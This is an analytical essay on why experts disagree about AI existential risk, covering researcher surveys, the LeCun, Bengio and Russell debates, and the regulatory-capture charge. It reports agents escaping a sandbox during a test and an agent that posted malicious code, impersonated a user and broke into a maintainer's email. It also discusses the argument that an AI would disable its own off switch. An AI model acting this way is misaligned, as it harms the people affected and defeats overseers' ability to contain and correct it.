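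These surveys show that researchers disagree, but not why. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) surveyed 111 people to find reasons, about a tenth of those he emailed. Most of the people he emailed had published at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. He also contacted doctoral students, some people he knew and safety researchers from a fellowship in Cambridge. He found that beliefs fell into two clusters. Some people saw AI as a controllable tool that has an off switch and no goals of its own, while others saw future AI as an agent that would develop drives towards self-preservation and control.

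People in the first cluster knew less about safety research. Across the whole sample, 63 per cent knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. Field suggests that explaining such concepts better would help. It may, but worried people are also more likely to read about safety, and his survey cannot separate the two explanations.

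In the same survey, 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These figures add up to 120 per cent, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, since a person can think a risk is real and still think it is generally overstated.

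### Who answers, and what a 10 per cent answer means

People who reply to a survey may have different opinions from those who do not, which is called response bias. If worried researchers were twice as likely to reply as unworried ones, and half the respondents gave at least 10 per cent, then only a third of the field would hold that view. Since 85 per cent of the researchers did not reply, an effect of that size is conceivable.

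At least one person is known to have stayed out of the survey because of his views. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, read the questions and declined. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many came from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and that some asked respondents to assume that people will eventually build machines able to outperform a human at every task. The general question about how good or bad such machines would be does make that assumption, but the three questions in the table do not.

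AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods defends the survey fairly well. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and about 95 per cent of those who started the survey finished it, so few people quit over the word "extinction". Researchers who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines, and so had no cause to promote, also gave a median of 5 per cent. Activists are therefore unlikely to have produced the result, but the figure comes partly from people who had barely considered the question.

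A bigger problem is what the percentages mean. When a weather forecaster gives a 10 per cent chance of rain, anyone can check a hundred such forecasts to see whether it rained about ten times. There is no such record for AI catastrophes, so a researcher who answers "10 per cent" is putting a number on how worried they feel.

In the table, the median for extinction through loss of control of AI was twice the median for extinction from AI by any route, although the first is only one form of the second and so cannot be more likely. No individual contradicted themselves, because different people answered each question, but a group that was measuring something would not produce that pattern. Grace and colleagues also cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked.

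Answers also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a public event on the subject at Harvard gave a median of around 50 per cent to a slightly reworded version of the first question. People who attend a talk about extinction are not typical, and the event also took place more than two years later.

A team at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI. It reported the results in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, which answers "Our survey suggests not". The response rate was 4 per cent, as AI Impacts points out. But the two surveys do not really conflict. A researcher who thinks there is a 5 per cent chance of extinction might well name disinformation as their main worry, because it is already happening.

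The field as a whole did not expect disaster, but a large part of it shared the signatories' view that the risk was too high to ignore. The surveys are solid enough to rule out the idea that only a fringe did. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that, by November 2026, over half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, only about 35 per cent had said that slower progress would make them most optimistic, though that was a different question.

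### Hinton and Bengio in late 2026

Hinton now thinks there is a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI will destroy humanity within the next few decades. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in September 2026 that this figure was "not grounded on science" and that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. *'We're creating alien beings'* (Constantin, 2026) describes an interview that October in which Hinton replied that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10 per cent chance of crashing.

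Huang is right that nobody has derived the number from data, but the same is true of any other number, including zero. Hinton's bus argument is a good one for caution if one accepts roughly 10 per cent, but it gives no reason to accept that figure. Other researchers' figures vary widely. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) collects several: more than 10 per cent within a decade from Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, about 50 per cent with no date from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and reportedly 70 per cent within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

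On 13 October 2026, less than three months after OpenAI revealed its agents' escape, Hinton and Bengio joined about 400 scientists in an open letter that is far more concrete than the extinction statement. According to Constantin, they called for a global organisation to write rules for containing models capable of hacking and to keep a register of failures. Kervin (2026) reports in *Scientists want tighter controls after AI containment failures* that they wanted such models cut off from the internet by default, and Nichols (2026) reports in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* that they wanted breaches made public.

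The main strength of this proposal is that people can support it without believing that AI could cause extinction. A public record of failures would also provide data, which the 2023 debate badly lacked. The default ban on internet access is harder. A model that is good at writing software is usually also good at breaking into it, so a strict rule would cover many ordinary commercial products, and companies would fight over the definition.

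The letter is close to Bengio's 2023 proposal not to give powerful models autonomy. He wrote then that the safest AI he could imagine would have no agency, only a scientific understanding of the world, and in 2025 he founded a non-profit, LawZero, to build such a system.

Hinton spoke in Toronto in November 2026, at a lecture series named after him. Shivaune Field's *‘Sock puppets’* (Forbes Australia, 2026) reports that he admitted assuming for most of his career that it would be good if neural networks became more intelligent than people. He said that superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed and that nobody knew how to control it. He compared human supervision of such a system to a five-year-old supervising a very tough adult. He also warned that training a system to give answers people like is different from making it pursue the goals they intended.

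Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who helped invent that kind of training, then gave an example. During a safety evaluation by Britain's AI Security Institute earlier that year, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub to complete a challenge. When the software's maintainers got in its way, it created a second account and posed as an ordinary user to persuade them that the request was reasonable. It also broke into a maintainer's email.

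In 2023, Bengio could only offer imagined cases of an AI that treats people as obstacles to a goal they had given it. This case and OpenAI's escape were real. They are strong evidence for that part of his argument and a good answer to Ng's request for a mechanism. They are much weaker evidence for the premise that such an AI could overpower everyone, since in both cases people found out what had happened and could still respond.

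## LeCun's counterarguments and the charge of regulatory capture

Yann LeCun shared a Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio but disagreed with both about the risk of human extinction from AI. On 22 June 2023 he debated Bengio at a public Munk Debate in Toronto on whether AI research and development poses an existential threat. Max Tegmark, whose institute had published the pause letter, joined Bengio in arguing that it does, while Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, joined LeCun in arguing that it does not.

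Before the debate, 67 per cent of the audience thought AI was an existential threat, and afterwards 64 per cent did. As von Wendt (2023) explains in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, the voting system failed at the end, so the organisers collected the second vote by email. It is unclear how many people replied, and the change may mean nothing.

LeCun and Mitchell also disagreed with each other. Mitchell expected AI to stay below human level for a long time, while LeCun expected machines to surpass people but thought they were about as likely as an asteroid to wipe out humanity. He had several reasons for thinking the risk was that low, some much better than others.

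### Planning and the physical world

LeCun told the *Financial Times* in October 2023 that the models of the time could not plan or truly reason and did not understand the world, according to The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*. He thought human-like AI would need several "conceptual breakthroughs". Mitchell gave a reason for this lack of understanding in an interview with Griffiths (2023) for The Hub, a Canadian news site. People learn about the world from infancy by acting on it, and they never write down much of what they learn, so a model trained on text misses that knowledge.

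Bengio agreed that something was missing, but he told Griffiths that researchers might find it within a few years or need decades, and that preparing for it would also take a long time. LeCun himself said there was "no question" that machines would eventually surpass people in most areas. So the claim that something is missing is about when the danger might arrive, and cannot show that there is none.

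LeCun's argument about planning looks much weaker now, since OpenAI's agents needed a long series of steps to carry out their hack in July 2026. He may still be right that such systems understand the physical world poorly, since breaking into a computer over the internet requires little such understanding. But this also means that an AI can do serious damage without understanding the physical world well.

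LeCun also told Griffiths that language models are "intrinsically unsafe" and would still be unsafe if companies could reach human-level intelligence by making them larger. He was not worried, because he did not believe larger models would get there. He bet that better designs would replace these models within five years, by June 2028. As of late 2026, the leading agents still run on large language models. If he loses the bet, his own view implies that people should be worried.

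### The wish to dominate

LeCun's best-known argument is that people confuse intelligence with a wish to dominate. He told Griffiths that humans, baboons and chimpanzees have that wish because they evolved in groups with hierarchies, while orangutans did not and have no such desire. He concludes that engineers can build machines that are both intelligent and subservient.

The main reply is instrumental convergence. As Bengio told Griffiths, an AI with almost any goal has a reason to preserve itself, and then perhaps to control the people around it.

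LeCun had already argued about this on Facebook in 2019 with Stuart Russell, Bengio and others. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange. Russell described a machine that is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person might switch it off, and the machine has a button that switches off the person.

Suppose the machine scores 1 if it delivers the coffee and 0 if it does not, and there is a 1 per cent chance that the person will switch it off on the way. Its expected score is 0.99 if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it presses the button. A machine that maximises its score will press the button, even though nobody gave it a survival instinct or a wish for power. It would do the same if the chance of being switched off were one in a million.

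LeCun replied that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to build such a machine without safeguards. If the designers subtract 10 points for harming a person, pressing the button scores −9 and the machine leaves the person alone. This works for the button, but the machine still gains by covering its own off switch or copying itself to another computer, unless the designers subtract points for those too. Richard Mallah, another participant, objected that there are too many such caveats to write in one by one.

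LeCun answered that people could add new terms to a system's objective whenever a problem appeared. He pointed out that Facebook, his employer, had stopped trying to maximise clicks several years earlier. Russell said this proved his point, since a capable company had given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people. They were both right about Facebook, but its software had no way to resist the correction, and they were arguing about whether a much more capable system would resist.

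Tony Zador, a neuroscientist who had written an article with LeCun, made a better objection. He argued that people would fight back if a machine attacked them, so unless the machine was all-powerful, attacking them would rarely be the best way to get coffee. This is a good reason to doubt that every badly designed AI would try to kill everyone. The argument applies less to smaller offences, such as hiding a mistake or getting around a restriction, because the machine risks little by committing them.

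The orangutan example is not very comforting either. Orangutans are endangered largely because people clear their forests, mostly for timber and farmland and not out of any particular wish to dominate them. Tegmark made the general point to Griffiths that humans have usually driven other species extinct as a by-product of wanting something else.

While trying to mediate in 2019, Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the problem and that Russell would not. That explains part of the disagreement, but the two sides also differed on how hard the problem was. LeCun compared a machine without safeguards to a car without brakes, and asked why anyone would be stupid enough to leave the safeguards out.

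Seven years later, LeCun explained the July hack in an interview for Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said, and blamed "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them. This closely resembles Russell's coffee machine example, with a test score as the goal instead of coffee. LeCun's explanation supports his view that no wish to dominate was involved, but it also means that engineers at a leading company had left out necessary safeguards.

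### Making AI safe as engineers made aircraft safe

LeCun had in mind a system he had proposed in 2022. One part predicts the results of each possible action, another scores those results, and the system chooses the actions that score best. Engineers would build fixed objectives and guardrails into the scoring, so the system would reject a harmful plan before carrying it out. He admitted to Griffiths that nobody had built it, "so we don't know if it works."

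A separate check on every plan would be an improvement, but it depends on the system predicting the harm and on the engineers having described harm correctly, which was the problem Russell had raised. Russell thought that fixed objectives were the mistake, and wanted machines that are uncertain about what people value and therefore avoid drastic actions. LeCun had moved some way towards this in 2019, when he said that part of the objective would have to be trainable so that people could teach the system to behave.

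LeCun expected engineers to work out the details gradually by building weaker systems first, running them in a sandbox, turning them off when they misbehaved and improving them. He did not expect superhuman AI to appear suddenly when somebody switched on a machine. He said that asking in 2023 how to make human-level AI safe was like asking for safe turbojets in 1930, before the technology existed.

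*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) replies to comparisons with ordinary technology that humanity would probably get only one chance to deal with a superintelligence. Aircraft engineers learned from crashes, none of which killed everyone. This is a good reply if the first serious failure is also the last, but LeCun disputed that. The July hack supports him to some extent, because it was a serious failure that people survived and could learn from. But his plan depends on sandboxes, and the sandbox in the July hack leaked. The plan also assumes that stronger systems will fail in the same ways as weaker ones, which might not be true of a system that can tell when engineers are testing it.

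He also told Griffiths that if people could not make such AI safe, they would not build it, just as they gave up on nuclear-powered cars. Swoboda and colleagues call this kind of reasoning the "checkpoints" argument, meaning that people will have several opportunities to stop before a disaster. They think the best opportunity comes before anyone builds a superintelligence, but that using it requires people to recognise the danger and every developer to hold back. Demand for AI is far greater than it was for nuclear-powered cars, and no lab stopped in response to the pause letter.

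The paper is less convincing about the later opportunities, such as switching the system off. It defines a superintelligence as something far better than people at nearly everything, including persuasion, then concludes that it would get around whatever people tried. Most of that conclusion is already contained in the definition, as in Bengio's essay. Risto Uuk, one of its authors, also works at Tegmark's Future of Life Institute.

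They also examine the argument that AI is only dangerous because people are careless, foolish or malicious, so it is enough to work on those failings. LeCun makes a version of this argument when he blames the July hack on poor oversight and calls it "totally preventable". They answer that people may need to study the extreme scenarios to find out which failings matter. A simpler answer is that people have always been careless, and a technology that is safe only in careful hands is dangerous. LeCun is right that better sandboxes would have prevented this hack, but he needs a reason to expect that the companies will build them every time.

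### Open models

LeCun and Bengio argued again in October 2023, this time on Facebook. VentureBeat's *AI pioneers Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio clash* reports that LeCun called on a "silent majority" of AI scientists to speak up for the technology. Bengio replied that nobody yet knew how to make powerful AI safe, and questioned whether companies should release open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. He compared releasing powerful systems this way to handing out dangerous weapons. LeCun rejected the comparison, saying AI is meant to enhance human intelligence, not to cause harm.

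An inventor's purpose does not determine how other people will use an invention. LeCun's stronger argument, made in June, was that the people defending against misuse would be more numerous and better funded, and so would have more powerful AI. His example was social media companies, which already used AI to find and remove terrorist propaganda. How much this advantage helps depends on whether defending is easier than attacking, as with Bengio's rogue AI.

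Open models have a particular disadvantage here, because nobody can recall one after release and users can train away its refusals. They also have advantages, since outsiders can study them, small companies can build on them without permission, and no single company can decide what everybody's AI will say. Bengio accepted that restricting access would reduce the danger without removing it. How much restriction is worthwhile depends on what the model can do, so a person can consistently support open release of today's models and oppose it for much more capable ones.

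### The charge of regulatory capture

On 29 October 2023 Tegmark wrote, in a post that DailyAI reproduces, that arguments about existential risk "can't be refuted with snark and corporate lobbying alone". LeCun replied that the other side was doing the lobbying. He accused Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry", and said that Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio were "giving ammunition" to people who wanted to ban open AI research. *Regulate Us!*, a forum discussion about a US Senate hearing, has the longest extract from his reply. He wrote that if the campaign succeeded, a small number of companies would control AI, and that this would be the real catastrophe.

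Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes its own regulation for its own benefit. In the version LeCun had in mind, big companies ask for strict rules because they can afford them and their competitors cannot. For example, a government might require a licence that costs $5 million a year (an invented figure), which would be affordable for a big company but not for a smaller competitor.

| Company's yearly budget | Share spent on the licence if everyone needs one | Share if companies under $100 million are exempt |
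|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 50% | 0% |
| $200 million | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| $10 billion | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The largest company would gladly pay 0.05 per cent of its budget to get rid of a competitor. With the exemption, the smallest company survives, and the licence mainly burdens mid-sized companies. The licence can threaten open models at any size, because a developer cannot promise to supervise or withdraw a model that thousands of strangers have already downloaded.

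LeCun's charge is true only if the companies lobbied for rules, the rules would burden small firms and open models, and the companies exaggerated the danger for that purpose. Many people also conclude from the charge that the danger is unreal.

The companies asked for rules in public. In May 2023, Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke the licence. The same month, he, Hassabis and Amodei discussed regulation with President Biden and Vice President Harris, the NZ Herald reported. But in June, *Time* magazine reported that OpenAI had also lobbied to weaken the European Union's AI Act, arguing that its general-purpose systems should not automatically count as high-risk. This lobbying suggests that OpenAI wanted rules it could accept, rather than only wanting to burden its competitors.

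Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, define regulatory capture as a policy that harms the public interest and results from industry influence, so weak rules won by lobbying can count as well. Early in 2024 they held 17 interviews with AI policy experts, none of whom worked for a company developing general-purpose AI. Most feared that companies would get weak regulation or none. Competition came up in only three interviews, and in two of those the expert doubted that companies were using regulation to keep competitors out. One said that regulatory barriers hardly mattered when training a model cost a billion dollars. Most of the experts did not think that companies had captured American AI policy, though many were worried about how much influence they had.

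Whether the rules would burden small firms depends mostly on the threshold. Altman told the senators that he did not want to slow down small companies or open-source projects, and a licence for only the most capable systems would have exempted nearly all of them in 2023. But thresholds can become stricter, and smaller firms can often afford capabilities that only the largest companies could afford a few years earlier. One of Wei and colleagues' experts, a former congressional staffer, suggested that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, so that its competitors have to spend money to catch up. This part of LeCun's charge is the most plausible, and it could be true even if no one is lying.

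The evidence that the companies exaggerated the danger to get such rules is much weaker. Andrew Ng had said in June 2023 that he could not see how AI would cause extinction. In October he made a similar accusation, telling the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies were creating fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open source. Hassabis denied that his company was seeking regulatory capture, but he would have denied it whether or not it was true.

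Alexander has better evidence from before the companies had anything to protect. Amodei took part in a long discussion about the dangers of superintelligence in October 2013, when he did not work in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In 2017, as an ordinary OpenAI employee, he was already talking about getting competing labs to cooperate on safety. Alexander also lists people who left the companies and kept warning about AI, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who risked about $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company.

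This makes it very unlikely that Amodei invented his fears to sell a licensing scheme. His company's proposals may still be self-interested, since people find it easy to believe in rules that suit them. This evidence is also of little use in judging executives whose early views are less well documented.

LeCun also had an interest as an executive of Meta, which released its Llama models openly and would have suffered from restrictions on open models. Wei and colleagues list him among people whose accusations of capture seemed to serve their own interests. The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future* defends him, arguing that he could have worked anywhere, so his statements probably reflected his beliefs, and that he may have started Meta's open strategy himself. That defence is fair, but anyone who accepts it should give similar weight to what Amodei said in 2013.

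Even if everything else were true, it would not follow that the danger is unreal. A company that sells fire alarms has a reason to exaggerate the risk of fire, but the risk still exists. If the executives had a motive to exaggerate, their opinions should carry less weight, but Russell's argument is unaffected. LeCun did not rely on this inference himself, since he said in the same exchange that he had made many arguments against the doomsday scenarios. He also wrote that very few of his colleagues believed in them, which is hard to reconcile with the surveys of AI researchers.

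LeCun's worry about a few companies controlling AI deserves to be taken seriously whatever one thinks about extinction risk. Bengio had said in 2019 that no person, company or AI should have too much power. The two disagreed about whether open models would prevent such a concentration of power or create something worse.

### The same dispute in 2026

The heads of the three companies now propose regulation in much more detail. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compares the proposals they published within about five weeks of each other in the summer of 2026. All three want outsiders to test the most capable models before release. Amodei wants a federal agency that can block a release, similar to the Federal Aviation Administration. Hassabis prefers a standards body that the industry pays for and the government oversees, with reviews that are voluntary at first. Altman wants an international forum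 under American leadership to certify companies and countries. Axios points out that the three companies already have the lawyers and security teams to get through such a process, while startups and open-source developers would find it much harder.

Hassabis's version carries the most obvious risk of capture, because the companies would pay for their own supervisor. Amodei's agency would be more independent, and it is close to what LeCun's comparison with turbojets suggests. Aircraft became safe partly because governments investigated crashes and refused to certify bad designs. LeCun accepts regulation of finished products but objects to regulating research and development. With AI, products and research are hard to separate, since OpenAI's agents did their hacking during a test.

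Critics have repeated the charge. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said in September 2026 that AI leaders who spread "doomsday narratives" must have "ulterior reasons", as Hong (2026) reports in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*. Huang sells the chips that all of these companies use, so he would lose money if they slowed down. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning who now works at a French public research institute, has no such obvious stake. He told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that "superintelligence" is a science-fiction term and that letting such talk dominate public debate is harmful. He attributed the alarm to naive young employees who want to feel important, which might explain why people would believe something false but doesn't show that it is false.

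Cerf's introduction to the interview refers to Silicon Valley's "doomers". Critics use this word for people who believe AI is likely to destroy humanity, and call the belief "doomerism". *Politico*, for instance, put "doomerism" in a 2024 headline about Nick Clegg, then a Meta executive, criticising the former British prime minister Rishi Sunak. The label is unhelpful because critics also apply it to people who think extinction is unlikely but possible, as many of the surveyed researchers do.

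LeCun has left Meta and founded AMI Labs. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, the company builds world models for use in industry. These are systems that learn to predict how their surroundings will change. LeCun therefore has a commercial interest in language models being a dead end, though he held that view long before founding the company. He told Forlini that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity and had "zero concerns" about the recent incidents with rogue agents.

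LeCun's view of the other side's motives seems to have changed more than his view of the risk. In Toronto, Mitchell had said it was "great marketing" for a company to claim that its AI could destroy humanity. LeCun now calls such warnings "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine", and calls Amodei "completely deluded". That implies Amodei believes in the danger and didn't invent it to get rules that suit his company, though he could still lobby for them.
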